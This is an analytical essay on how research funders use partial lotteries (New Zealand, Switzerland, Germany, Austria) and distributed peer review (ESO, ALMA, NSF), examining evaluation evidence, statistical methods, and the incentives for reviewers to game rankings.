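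The rule for split opinions greatly affects an applicant's chance of reaching the draw. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of finding the biologist's idea transformative. All three will find it so only 34% of the time, but at least two will 78% of the time. If the committee takes up split cases and nobody changes their mind, her chance more than doubles.

This screen also rejects sound but ordinary work, which many panels would rank highly. If Explorer Grants fund more novel projects than the council's other grants do, the reason may be the screening question rather than the lottery.

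In the first round the council funded three of 116 applications, or 2.6%. In 2021 it funded 15 of 65, or 23%, because the budget had grown and fewer people had applied. Most applicants who answered a survey accepted the lottery. The council has approved lotteries for two more schemes, but up to 2022 it had enough money to fund those schemes without a lottery. In 2024 it issued guidelines for another round of Explorer Grants.

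### What the New Zealand trial measured

Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, treated the draw as a randomised trial of the effect of winning a grant. They followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years and compared how much the two groups published and were cited.

Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.67 to 1.39. They were cited at 1.06 times the rate of losers, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.43. A grant might therefore have cut a researcher's publications by a third, raised them by 39%, or anything in between, so the results don't show that the money made no difference. Judging by the width of the interval, a trial would need roughly 700 researchers, eight times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting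 a 20% rise in publications.

In a summary published by Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the trial a proof of concept. His team is continuing the work with the British Academy's small grants lottery.

An effect would be hard to see in this scheme. Losers can reapply, and some may find funding elsewhere, which narrows the gap between them and the winners. With two-year grants, there are only about two years of follow-up after the work ends, and novel papers tend to gain recognition slowly.

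Even a much larger trial of this kind would not show whether a lottery selects better or worse proposals than a panel. Suppose a council funds 15 of 40 proposals by lot, and an excellent panel would have picked a far better 15. On average, the draw spreads the panel's picks between the funded and unfunded groups in proportion to their size. Comparing the two groups would therefore give the same average result whether the panel's judgement was excellent or worthless.

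To test the rule, the council would need to know what a panel would have chosen, but its reviewers don't rank the pool. It could ask them to rank it, keep the ranking sealed until after the draw, and then see whether the winners they had ranked highly did better than those they had ranked low. It could compare the novelty of the 15 top-ranked proposals with that of the 15 drawn ones as soon as the draw was done.

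A funder's choice of selection rule probably affects which research gets done, because researchers abandon many rejected projects. If most losing applicants carried out the same projects anyway, changing the rule would not change the science very much.

The New Zealand trial counted publications, citations and media coverage, none of which measures novelty. The scheme assesses novelty only when reviewers decide whether a proposal is transformative, and the winners and losers in the trial had all passed that test.

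### Switzerland: drawing lots near the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main research funder, adopted a draw to settle close funding decisions, not to get more novel research. It expected a sharp rise in applications for its Postdoc.Mobility fellowships, which pay junior researchers to work abroad. Panels had trouble separating similar proposals near the funding line, and the foundation worried that they would fall back on irrelevant criteria or bias. Bendiscioli and colleagues describe the draw as a tiebreaker meant to make these decisions quicker and easier to explain. Staff wrote to applicants about "drawing lots" and avoided the word "lottery" because it suggested gambling.

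The foundation tried the draw in two fellowship calls in 2019. Two panel members scored each proposal from 1 to 6. The foundation then funded the best proposals and rejected the worst without further discussion. Panels met to discuss the middle group and score it again. If a panel could not separate the proposals near the funding line, one member drew numbered slips in capsules from a transparent bowl, on camera. Twelve proposals, about 4% of the total, entered a draw, and eight won.

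Panels found it hard to decide which proposals belonged in the draw, especially when there was no obvious gap in the scores. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* presents a statistical method for this, developed by Rachel Heyard and colleagues, several of whom worked for the foundation.

Their method starts by separating a proposal's quality from the habits of the people who scored it. In simplified form, the score that panel member $j$ gives proposal $i$ is

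$$y_{ij} = \bar{y} + \theta_i + \lambda_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average score of all proposals, $\theta_i$ is how much better or worse than average this one is, $\lambda_{ij}$ reflects how generous the panel member usually is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The correction helps when someone misses a vote. If nine members give a proposal a 5 and a habitually strict member gives it a 3, its average is 4.8. If the strict member has to abstain because of a conflict of interest, the average is 5.0. Near the funding line that difference could decide a grant, though it has nothing to do with the proposal.

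The method then calculates each proposal's expected rank, which takes into account how uncertain its quality is:

$$ER_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} \Pr(\theta_i \leq \theta_k)$$

An applicant's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is at least as good. If the biologist has three rivals, and the model gives them chances of 90%, 60% and 30% of being at least as good as her, her expected rank is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3, or 2.8.

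Finally, the method sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover. Each proposal gets a 50% credible interval, a range of ranks with an even chance of containing its true rank. Proposals whose interval overlaps the line enter the draw. A proposal is funded without a draw if its whole interval ranks better than the line, and rejected if its whole interval ranks worse.

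The researchers illustrated this with scores from the fellowship call of February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method would fund the top five, reject the bottom five, and draw two winners from the four proposals ranked sixth to ninth. A plain ranking would have funded the sixth and seventh. The draw gives all four an even chance, so on average one of the two winners would be a proposal that the plain ranking rejected. The method would also draw two winners from four in the panel for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In the other three panels, the proposals near the funding line were far enough apart that no draw would be needed.

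Across the five panels, eight of the 79 discussed proposals would enter a draw for four of the 32 grants. Those eight are about 4% of the 181 proposals submitted, the same share as in the pilot. On average, two of the four grants would go to proposals that a plain ranking would have rejected, so the draw would add only two novel grants to the call even if every proposal ranked just below the funding line were highly novel.

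The size of the draw depends on the width of the interval. The researchers describe their choice of a 50% interval as political. They wanted to keep the groups small because lotteries are controversial. If the uncertainty in the ranks followed a bell curve, a 95% interval would be almost three times as wide, and far more proposals would enter the draw. The foundation could therefore leave more to chance just by widening the interval.

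The researchers also tested the method on simulated calls in which they knew the true ranking. With ten panel members scoring 50 proposals, the simplest version reduced the average squared error in rank from 4.31 under plain averaging to 3.72. The simulated panel members had no dislike of novelty, so this improvement comes from handling noise better. The method can correct for one member who is strict with everybody, but if all the members take half a point off a novel proposal, the model treats the deduction as lower quality and reduces $\theta_i$ to match. According to a University of Lübeck listing of a 2025 paper, tie-breaking lotteries also can't correct bias in who applies.

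The foundation found in its evaluation that applicants and panel members generally accepted the draw, and that the number of applications did not rise after the draw began. The evaluation did not measure novelty, and Bendiscioli and colleagues note that too few proposals had entered a draw to say much about its effects. The foundation also plans to compare the careers of applicants who won fellowships with those of applicants who lost a draw. Like the New Zealand trial, this comparison will show how a fellowship affects the people who get it. At 12 drawn proposals a year, it would take more than seven years to reach even New Zealand's 88 researchers.

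After the pilot, the foundation allowed draws in all its schemes, becoming the first national funder to do so. Under a procedure planned for 2022, panels rank the proposals on scientific quality, and a separate committee uses the new method to set the funding line and decide whether to hold a draw.

### Germany: jury picks alongside drawn projects

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private funder independent of the car company, made the first grants under its "Experiment!" scheme in 2013. The scheme funded bold ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering. Researchers had up to 18 months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing, and the foundation accepted that some projects would fail. A jury of eight to ten people chose the winners from short anonymous proposals.

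After four rounds the results disappointed the foundation. Only a few per cent of applicants won, and the jury had to choose among many proposals of similar quality. Jurors mostly decided by consensus and seldom used the wildcard that let each of them rescue one project. The topics were less varied than the foundation had hoped, and a small jury could not cover every subject. Women and younger researchers often reached the shortlist but rarely won. In 2017 the foundation doubled the number of grants it planned to award and introduced a draw for the extra ones.

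The Volkswagen Foundation reports that 594 people applied to its first funding round with a lottery, in autumn 2017. Staff shortlisted 119 applications, and the jury chose 17 of these for direct funding. The lottery pool contained 85 applications, including the jury's 17 choices. Staff and jurors then drew 17 balls from a bingo set. If a ball belonged to a project the jury had already chosen, they did not draw a replacement.

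Including the jury's picks in the lottery made the scheme a much better experiment. If the foundation had drawn only from the proposals the jury passed over, the drawn group would have been weaker than the jury's group whenever the jury had any skill. Instead, the drawn projects are a random sample of everything the jury considered good enough to fund, so comparing them with the jury's picks tests the selection rule itself, which New Zealand's trial could not do.

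Because the jury's 17 favourites were also in the draw, fewer than half the grants came from chance alone. A draw of 17 from 85 should include about three of those favourites and add about 14 new winners, for about 31 grants in total.

In the first round, staff rejected 80% of the applications before any juror saw them, and only 14% of all applications entered the draw. If staff rejected unusual ideas because they were wary of them or misunderstood them, the draw could not bring those ideas back. The draw also came too late to save staff much work. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, notes in its summary of the scheme that the number of applications made shortlisting slow.

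### What the "Experiment!" evaluation found

The foundation spent about 1.5% of the scheme's grant money on an outside evaluation. Martina Röbbecke and Dagmar Simon, of the consultancy EvaConsult, surveyed and interviewed grantees and observed a jury meeting. Because the scheme accepted failure, they relied mainly on what people told them instead of counting papers.

**Risk and topics.** The preliminary evaluation concluded that the draw had encouraged riskier proposals and made the funded projects more diverse. In the surveys, 84% of respondents thought a draw encouraged risky applications, and 80% thought it gave high-risk research a better chance. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* reports that grantees believed the draw helped niche subjects that a jury from big disciplines might overlook.

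These are opinions, and they come only from winners. In the later survey rounds, 25 of the 28 winners from 2017 and 25 of the 37 from 2018 replied. The evaluators did not survey unsuccessful applicants, partly because there were thousands of them and partly because of European data protection law. Winners have a reason to think well of the process that picked them. The foundation also did not tell them whether the jury or the draw had selected them, so they could not compare their own case with others. It is plausible that the draw brought in riskier work, but this is weak evidence for it.

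**Women and younger researchers.** Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that women received one in six grants before 2017 and one in four with the draw, which matched their share of applications. The evaluation attributes the rise to the draw's effect on younger researchers, who include a higher share of women than professors do. This explanation makes sense because a draw tends to reproduce the make-up of its pool.

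The numbers are small, however. Women were about 11 of the 67 earlier grantees (one in six) and received about 29 of the 117 later grants (one in four). Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The foundation also doubled the number of grants that year, and some jurors had suggested letting the jury pick twice as many winners instead of adding a lottery. A jury with more grants to give might also have chosen more women and more unusual subjects. Comparing the jury's choices with the projects drawn by lot in the same rounds would avoid this problem.

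**Quality.** Only one of the three schemes has published results that directly compare selection rules. Knoke reports that 60% of projects led to publications whether they were chosen by jury or by lottery, and that the two groups did not differ in patent applications. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme, takes this as proof that fairness and diversity did not reduce quality.

That is too strong. If the comparison covered all 117 projects from the lottery years, split about evenly, the true difference in publication rates could still be as large as 18 percentage points in either direction. Publication is also a weak measure of how good or original the work was. Still, the result does not support the fear, shared by 56% of surveyed grantees, that a draw would let in weaker projects. A large fall in quality would probably have shown up, though one as small as the imaginary call suggests would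 not have.

The foundation closed "Experiment!" after its eighth call, as it usually does with successful programmes once they have set an example. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023) and *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* (Simon, 2025) have since presented selected findings, and Simon suggests that the scheme could inspire other funders. The new German Agency for Transfer and Innovation has already followed, using a partial lottery for its "Innovation Sprints" grants.

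"Experiment!" never scored proposals for novelty, although its design would suit such a test. The foundation published summaries of all the winning projects and has records of which ones the jury picked. Someone could label the summaries with keywords, as Boudreau and colleagues did at the medical school, and check whether the drawn projects combined ideas in more unusual ways than the jury's did. With 117 projects, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentile points or more in average novelty. That would be enough to reveal a strong jury preference for safe work, but not a mild one.

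## What the Austrian evaluation found about novelty under a lottery

The evaluators of 1000 Ideas, an Austrian scheme, claim that a lottery gives researchers with novel publication records a better chance of funding, which the New Zealand, Swiss and German evaluations did not test. A fair draw can't have this effect, because it ignores everything about the applicants. The result probably depends on about 20 losing applications, and it describes applicants' earlier papers, not their proposals. In the evaluators' own survey, the people the jury chose outright were the most likely to call their ideas risky, which is weak evidence against the claim. The scheme seems to attract unusual ideas, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the draw from the effects of anonymity, the call's brief and the small grants.

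### How 1000 Ideas selects projects

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) set up its 1000 Ideas programme for early-stage basic research that its ordinary peer review was likely to reject as too risky. In five calls between 2020 and 2025, the programme received 1,135 applications and funded 107, or 9%. Grants last two years and average about €150,000. In one funded project, researchers switched off a single gene in mice with cerebral malaria, and the survival rate rose from 0% to 100%.

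The biologist would submit about seven pages that don't reveal who she is. Two members of FWF's Scientific Board would score her proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach to the research and its risks. If it averaged about 4 or more, it would go into Group A, and two members of an international jury would have to review it. If the average were lower but the two scores were more than two points apart, it would go into Group B, where a juror may review a proposal but doesn't have to. All other proposals go into Group C, where review is also optional. In one recent call with about 220 applications, 50 to 60 were in Group A and about ten in Group B.

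The jury then meets, decides which proposals are worth funding, and recommends some of them for an outright award. The Board draws a similar number of winners from the fundable pool, using sealed letters. FWF doesn't tell winners whether the jury or the draw selected them. Applicants who lose the draw can resubmit to the next call, but those rejected earlier cannot.

### The claim that the lottery favours novelty

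FWF commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the scheme. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) measured five traits of the papers applicants had published before applying. It estimated how the chance of funding changed when a trait rose by one standard deviation, separately for applications in the lottery and for all the others. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

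| Trait of past papers | Outside the lottery | In the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, adjusted for field | −0.2 (0.9) | −15.8 (6.6) |
| "Novel interdisciplinarity" | −2.0 (0.9) | +10.5 (5.1) |
| Disruption index | −0.4 (2.0) | +52.6 (27.6) |
| Distance of the text from earlier work | −2.0 (1.1) | +3.3 (8.7) |
| Citations in policy documents | −38.0 (14.6) | −30.9 (57.0) |

The main result, for novel interdisciplinarity, covers 780 applications. Vingre and colleagues conclude that the lottery weakens the role of past citations and makes applicants with more novel records more likely to win. In her essay for the Research on Research Institute, Vingre writes that the lottery "changes what gets funded".

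The label "novel interdisciplinarity" is misleading because the index measures how widely a paper's references are spread across fields, and a paper can cite many fields without containing a new idea. The measure closest to novelty is the distance between a paper's text and earlier work, but the estimate for the lottery group is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### What a fair draw should show

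In a fair draw, every figure in the last column should be close to zero. A draw that raised interdisciplinary applicants' chances by ten points would be as biased as a panel that lowered them by ten points. The same standard applies to the 15.8-point loss for well-cited applicants.

Vingre and colleagues warn that their results are only indicative and that few applications reached the lottery, but they don't report how many did or define the variable "selected in lottery". One can work out roughly what they did from other numbers in the evaluation.

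The variable most likely marks everyone who entered the draw, although its label, taken literally, covers only the winners. If it marked only winners, everyone in the group would have been funded, and the model could not have produced an estimate. The group can't include the outright awards either, because the group outside the lottery would then have no successes.

The survey gives a rough idea of how many people that was. In it, 63 award holders and 225 unfunded applicants answered a question about risk. The evaluators sorted these 288 people into 30 whom the jury funded outright, 39 who were in the lottery and 219 whom reviewers rejected before it. The other 33 award holders must have won the lottery, so only six of the 39 lost. About 62% of award holders and 29% of unfunded applicants answered the survey, which suggests that the lottery had about 53 winners and 21 losers in all.

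The regression fits this estimate. In a logit model, the kind the evaluators used, the average effect of a trait is

$$\text{average effect} = \beta \times \overline{p(1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ is the trait's coefficient, $p$ is an applicant's chance of success, and the bar means an average over applicants. For interdisciplinarity in the lottery group, the effect is 0.105 and the coefficient is 0.594, so the average of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.18. That corresponds to a success rate of about 77% or 23%, and the survey counts point to the higher figure. If so, nearly three quarters of the proposals in the draw won, and the claim about novelty depends on how some 20 losers differed from some 50 winners.

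In the survey, 42 unfunded applicants answered a question about how much they had revised their proposals, which was meant for people who had lost the draw and resubmitted, but the counts leave only six losers. Many of the 42 may have misread the question. The evaluators' records of who entered the draw may also have been incomplete, in which case the lottery group itself would be wrong.

### Chance, missing records and differences between calls

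Luck could explain part of the pattern. A fair draw would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the one for interdisciplinarity about 4% of the time. If the five traits tested were independent, a fair draw would make at least one look significant about 23% of the time and two or more about 2% of the time. Two did, but the traits probably aren't independent, and standard errors are unreliable in a group with so few losers. The estimate for disruption also suggests an unstable model, because an applicant with a 77% chance of winning can't gain 53 percentage points.

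The evaluators' data cleaning could also create a false link. For anyone who ever won a 1000 Ideas grant, they kept only the first successful application. If the biologist lost the draw in 2021 and won outright in 2022, her loss would disappear from the data. Suppose 70 people enter a fair draw, half of them with interdisciplinary records, and 25 from each half win. Four of the ten interdisciplinary losers later win outright, compared with one of the ten others. After the deletions, the interdisciplinary group appears to have won 25 of 31 draws (81%) and the other group 25 of 34 (74%). The seven-point gap comes entirely from the deleted losses. Nobody has reported which losers later succeeded, so the bias could also run the other way.

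Pooling several calls could have a similar effect. The odds in the draw and the mix of applicants probably varied from year to year. If the calls with the best odds attracted more interdisciplinary researchers, those researchers would seem to do better in the lottery even if every draw was fair. The tables for this model list no controls for the year of the call.

The figures for decisions made outside the lottery are more believable. Applicants who were one standard deviation more interdisciplinary had about 30% lower odds of an outright award, similar to the penalties other studies found in Switzerland and at the European Research Council. The Austrian reviewers did not see publication lists, so they were probably reacting to the proposals. In the lottery, such applicants' share of the grants would on average match their share of the pool, but the evaluators did not report how many of them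 reached the pool.

### Who called their ideas risky

In the survey, 57% of the applicants funded outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. If juries avoid risk and lotteries correct for it, we would expect the drawn projects to be riskier than the jury's favourites.

These differences are small for the number of people involved. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the outright awards and the lottery group about 40% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between the outright awards and the rejections about 8% of the time. The survey therefore doesn't show that the jury preferred risk, but it also doesn't support the idea that the lottery funded risky projects the jury had passed over.

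Funded applicants may remember their ideas as more daring than they were, which could inflate the gap between them and rejected applicants. This bias is less likely to explain the gap between applicants funded outright and the lottery group, because most of the lottery group also won funding and FWF had not told anyone how they were selected.

On other questions, award holders looked no more radical than unfunded applicants. About 85% of each group strongly agreed that their idea was novel or unconventional. Award holders were somewhat less likely to strongly agree that their project challenged core assumptions in their field (31% against 38%) or offered new interdisciplinary perspectives (40% against 49%).

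### Spread, novelty after funding and failure

Vingre and colleagues also studied what researchers published after the funding decision. They did not separate projects chosen by lottery from those funded outright, so the results apply to the scheme as a whole. The measures cover everything a researcher published, and a two-year grant may account for a small part of that.

The evaluators compared 1000 Ideas with FWF's Principal Investigator grants, its standard scheme for individual projects. After adjusting for each researcher's usual level of citations, they found that citations had a standard deviation of 3.01 for researchers funded by 1000 Ideas and 2.45 for those with standard grants. They interpret the wider spread as a sign of high-risk, high-reward funding. But unsuccessful applicants show a similar gap, at 2.97 for 1000 Ideas and 2.52 for the standard scheme, so about four fifths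 of the difference seems to come from who applies. The evaluators treat the two unfunded groups as alike because the difference between them was not statistically significant, but a noisy estimate of 0.45 doesn't show that there is no difference.

Interdisciplinarity rose by 0.027 more among researchers funded by 1000 Ideas than among unfunded applicants. The index averages 0.54 and has a standard deviation of 0.16, so this is about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but the rise relative to the standard grants was 0.023 and narrowly missed that level. The text of funded researchers' papers did not become more distant from earlier work, and their average citations did not increase. The money may have led researchers to draw on a wider range of fields, but the evaluation found no sign that it made their ideas more novel.

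Of the 56 award holders who answered a question about failure, 12 (21%) said they had met one, such as a hypothesis that the data did not support. Another 25 said their projects were still under way. Among the 31 who answered yes or no, the failure rate was 39%. That suggests the projects were uncertain, but the evaluators did not ask holders of standard grants the same question, and hypotheses fail in ordinary research too. Every award holder who gave an opinion said that a project had produced valuable insights even where its original approach did not work, so we can't use the answers to tell useful failures from useless ones.

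### What anonymity, the brief, small grants and the draw might each have done

Every applicant to 1000 Ideas faced the same combination of features, and the standard scheme differs in almost all of them. Its grants run for four years and are usually much larger, and its proposals aren't anonymous. Comparing the two schemes therefore can't show the effect of any one feature, though the survey and interviews give some clues.

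The call's brief probably had a large effect on what people submitted. FWF tells applicants that the "courage to fail" matters more than the chances of success. Almost half of both award holders and unfunded applicants said that the call had prompted an entirely new idea. Since the two groups answered alike, the brief seems to have had this effect before selection.

Small grants make failure less damaging for everyone. FWF doesn't allow the grants to pay for PhD students, whose careers may depend on one project, and project leaders must already hold at least a half-time post. Nearly 90% of both groups said the chance to test a high-risk idea with seed funding was a major reason for applying, and 56% of award holders said their project would not have happened without the grant. These are recollections from people who want the scheme to continue, so the true share may be lower.

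About a third of applicants wrote their proposals differently because of anonymity. The postdoctoral researchers the evaluators interviewed thought it had helped them. Anonymity may also increase risk directly, because reviewers can't check whether the applicant has the skills to do the work. However, it is imperfect in a small country. One reviewer with seven competitors in a specialised field had tried to guess who wrote proposals and was right once and wrong once. The evaluators therefore suggest that international reviewers or trained staff take over the first screening from the Austrian-based Board.

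The draw seems to have influenced applicants the least. Only about one in six said it had affected their decision to apply, and a similar share said it had changed how they prepared their proposal. Only 60% of award holders and 48% of unfunded applicants strongly agreed that they had been aware of the draw when they applied. If the draw made the portfolio more novel, it must have done so mostly at the final selection, where the evidence is weakest.

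### How FWF responded

In this scheme, 81% of award holders and 57% of unfunded applicants call the draw acceptable. About half of each group also think it raises the risk of funding poor projects.

In its formal response, FWF agreed to keep 1000 Ideas as a separate scheme with small budgets, anonymous review and "the possibility of partial randomization". This wording allows calls without a draw. The evaluators had advised that a lottery would be harder to justify if FWF could fund 30–40% of applications and roughly that share passed the quality threshold. FWF will also consider holding two calls a year, using more international reviewers, and trying anonymity or a draw in other programmes. It plans to ask grantees about negative results and changes of direction. All of this depends on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

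FWF also promised to set criteria in advance for using the draw and to report afterwards on its use. If those reports include the size of each pool and the number of winners drawn from it, other researchers could check whether each draw was fair. To find out whether the draw adds novelty, they would also need the proposals, scored for novelty at each stage from the Board's screen to the final awards.

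## How distributed review works and what the telescope trials found

Astronomers have tested distributed review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, on a larger scale than any grant funder has. At ESO and ALMA, applicants agreed with one another about as often as panel members did before their meetings. Neither observatory measured how novel the proposals were, so the trials can't show whether applicants rate unusual ideas more favorably than panels do. One version of distributed review rewards reviewers for matching the group's ranking, which gives them a reason to hide their support for unusual ideas.

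### From the deadline to the ranked list

The funder decides how many proposals each applicant must read. Merrifield and Saari simulated a round with 100 applicants who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other in true merit. When each applicant read eight proposals, the error in the combined ranking was also about ten places. Anyone who submits three proposals has to review three sets. This discourages careless extra applications, but it may also discourage a researcher from submitting a long shot alongside her main proposal.

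Software then assigns the proposals. In its trial, ESO did not assign reviewers proposals by anyone at their own institute, and asked them to declare close personal ties and direct rivalries. A funder can assign the remaining proposals at random or match them to each reviewer's expertise. ALMA matched keywords in its first two years of distributed review. Since 2023 it has used machine learning to infer reviewers' expertise from the proposals they have submitted.

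Reviewers then grade their proposals, as at ESO, or rank them, as at ALMA. Ranking removes differences in strictness, which are hard to estimate from eight grades, but it forces every reviewer to put something last even if the whole set is excellent. Merrifield and Saari combine the rankings with a modified Borda count. A reviewer with $m$ proposals gives $m-1$ points to the best, $m-2$ to the next, and so on down to 0. If $m$ reviewers read each proposal, its score is

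$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points}}{m(m-1)}$$

When seven reviewers each rank seven proposals, a proposal can receive at most 42 points. If the biologist's reviewers give her 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 0, she receives 28 of the 42 points, a score of 0.67. Luck affects the score, because an average proposal that is ranked in several weak sets receives nearly full points.

ALMA rejects the proposal of any applicant who fails to submit their reviews. In ESO's trial, the volunteers had no telescope time at stake, but 167 of 172 still finished their reviews by the deadline.

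Distributed review has no meeting, so a reviewer who knows that another team did the proposed work decades ago cannot tell the others. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* describes a review form with a "fatal flaw" box for reporting such problems, and Merrifield and Saari suggested that experts check the winning proposals. ALMA lets reviewers read one another's anonymous comments and then revise their rankings, but reviewers have changed only 6.5% of them.

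### The temptation to mark rivals down

Every reviewer is competing with the people she reviews. In the example with seven reviewers, a reviewer who ranks a rival last instead of first lowers the rival's total by six points out of a possible 42. In a group of 25 proposals with evenly spaced scores, that moves the rival down about three places.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated such a group in which the top 15% of proposals were funded. One applicant with a borderline proposal ranked the seven proposals she reviewed in reverse order of merit, while everyone else ranked honestly and accurately. This raised her chance of funding by as much as 30%.

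Reviewers have less to gain from marking down rivals in a larger call. A reviewer in that group handles seven of her 24 rivals, but an ALMA reviewer handles ten of about 1,600, so even sabotaging all ten would hardly improve her own position. ESO ranks each telescope's proposals separately, and it barred one group of volunteers from reviewing proposals for the telescope they had applied to use, so they also had little to gain from a harsh grade. The Volkswagen Foundation used a trimmed mean, but Denecke still lists "some evidence of gaming" among the findings from interviews about its trial.

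Collusion is harder to prevent. In another of Naghizadeh and Liu's simulations, an applicant who had been assigned a friend's proposal ranked it first and reversed the order of the others. The friend's chance of funding rose by close to 30%, while the applicant's own chance fell by about 0.3%. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest asking applicants to declare conflicts of interest before they see the list of competitors, never letting two applicants review each other's proposals, and having experts check the top-ranked proposals.

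### The reward for agreeing with the group

Merrifield and Saari wanted to make honest reviewing pay. Their scheme asks each reviewer to rank proposals in the order in which she thinks the community would rank them, not by her own preferences. After combining the rankings, the observatory compares her list with the group's and calculates

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the differences in place}}{\lfloor m^2/2 \rfloor}$$

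The brackets mean rounding down, so with seven proposals the divisor is 24. A reviewer who ranks the proposals exactly as the group does gets $Q = 1$, and one who reverses the group's order gets 0. The observatory would move a reviewer's own proposal up the final list for a high $Q$ and down for a low one. In a simulation with some careless and some malicious reviewers, $Q$ separated both kinds from the honest ones fairly well. The paper gives 0.6 and 0.3 as possible cut-offs and describes moves of up to ten places in a list of 100 as acceptable.

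Suppose the biologist reviews seven proposals under these rules. One of them, U, is so unusual that she expects the other reviewers to rank it last. She thinks it is the best of the seven but agrees with the group about the order of the rest.

| Proposal | U | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the group's ranking | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Place in her honest ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
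| Difference | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences add up to 12, so her $Q$ is 0.5 and she gets no promotion. If she puts U last, her $Q$ is 1 and she moves up ten places. Most reviewers will probably qualify for the promotion, so if she ranks honestly, they will overtake her. In a call with 20 grants, she could fall from 15th place to 25th and lose her funding because she praised a competitor's idea.

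Her support could help U, since six points out of 42 could lift it by about 14 places in a list of 100 with evenly spaced scores. She could compromise by ranking U third, which gives a $Q$ of 0.67 and keeps her promotion. If she ranks U second, her $Q$ falls to 0.58 and she loses the promotion. Under this rule, a reviewer can therefore give an unpopular proposal mild support but is penalized for the strong support that an unusual proposal most needs.

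The reward could also lead reviewers to give a low rank to a proposal they all like. If all seven of U's reviewers privately admire it but each expects the others to dislike it, they will all rank it last. The group's ranking then seems to confirm their expectation, and they all receive the reward.

Merrifield and Saari saw this danger, which they called a drift towards "conservative mediocrity". They proposed telling all reviewers to support exciting speculative proposals, so that each would expect the others to rank such proposals highly. That could help if reviewers share an enthusiasm but hide it. It does little for a proposal with only one real supporter, although the medical school experiment suggests that such proposals may be uncommon. Nobody has measured how often reviewers change their rankings to match the group.

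Divided opinions can hurt a strong proposal even when reviewers are honest. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a proposal that half its reviewers overrated and half underrated. If the proposal was among the best of 25, its chance of funding fell, because those who overrated it could not rank it much higher, while those who underrated it could rank it far lower. The same disagreement raised the chance of funding for a proposal that would normally have missed out. Reviewers also lost part of their reward because they disagreed with one another.

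### The American pilot of 2013

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic research outside medicine, announced a trial of this reward for an engineering programme on sensors. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* set out the rules. Program staff would divide proposals into groups of 25 to 40, and each applicant would review seven from the same group within 30 days or be disqualified. The bonus was

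$$B = 2a\,\frac{24 - d}{24}$$

where $d$ is the sum of the differences in place and $a$ is the average gap between the scores of neighbouring proposals. A perfect match was therefore worth about two places. With $d$ at 12, the biologist would get one place instead of two. One place matters only near the funding line, but at a 15% success rate a group of 25 has only about four grants.

NSF called the bonus an incentive to review honestly, but it told applicants to rank proposals as they thought the group would. The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher pointed out this contradiction in *NSF Reviewing Trial Run* (2013), a post on his blog My Biased Coin. He also doubted that the group's view was the right standard, noting that one dissenter on an ordinary NSF panel can sometimes persuade the others that they were wrong. However, applicants in the trial also wrote full reviews and gave separate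 scores, and the program director made the final decisions, so a reviewer who hid her enthusiasm in the ranking could still express it in the review.

NSF seems to have gone ahead with the reward. UC Irvine's *Want a grant?* (2014) quotes a Science article saying that the agency gave reviewers a "positive incentive to do a good job". Another summary from Science, *A radical change in peer review*, reports that the pilot saved time and money, that the reviews seemed about as good as usual, and that officials were considering whether to expand it. The pilot covered 131 applications, and NSF never published a report on it. Another American agency, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, ran a similar pilot in 2016 and did not publish a report either, so nobody outside these agencies can tell whether the bonus changed any decisions or discouraged support for unusual proposals.

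ESO and ALMA adopted Merrifield and Saari's basic idea without the reward. Both simply combine the grades or rankings that reviewers submit.

### ESO's experiment with applicants as reviewers

Wolfgang Kerzendorf, Ferdinando Patat and colleagues describe ESO's trial in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*. They ran it in the round that opened in August 2018. The 172 volunteers, 23% of that round's lead applicants, each submitted one proposal to the trial and reviewed eight. The regular panels also judged these proposals, and only the panels' decisions counted.

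The researchers assigned proposals to 60 of the volunteers much as ESO assigns them to panels, at random within a broad field. For the other 112 they used text analysis. A program turned each of a volunteer's published papers into a list of word weights, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and added the lists together into a profile. It weighted the words in each proposal the same way and measured how closely the proposal matched the profile. Each volunteer got the four closest available proposals, two from the middle of the range and two of the most distant. The program's estimate flatly contradicted what reviewers said about their own expertise in only about 10% of cases.

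Text matching might work less well for a very novel proposal, because nobody may have published anything close to it, but the trial did not test this. In the survey, 91 of 147 volunteers said either that they had struggled with proposals on unfamiliar subjects and might not always have been fair, or that their judgement was unsatisfactory. But experts and non-experts gave similar grades, unlike in the medical school experiment, where reviewers were harsher on their own field.

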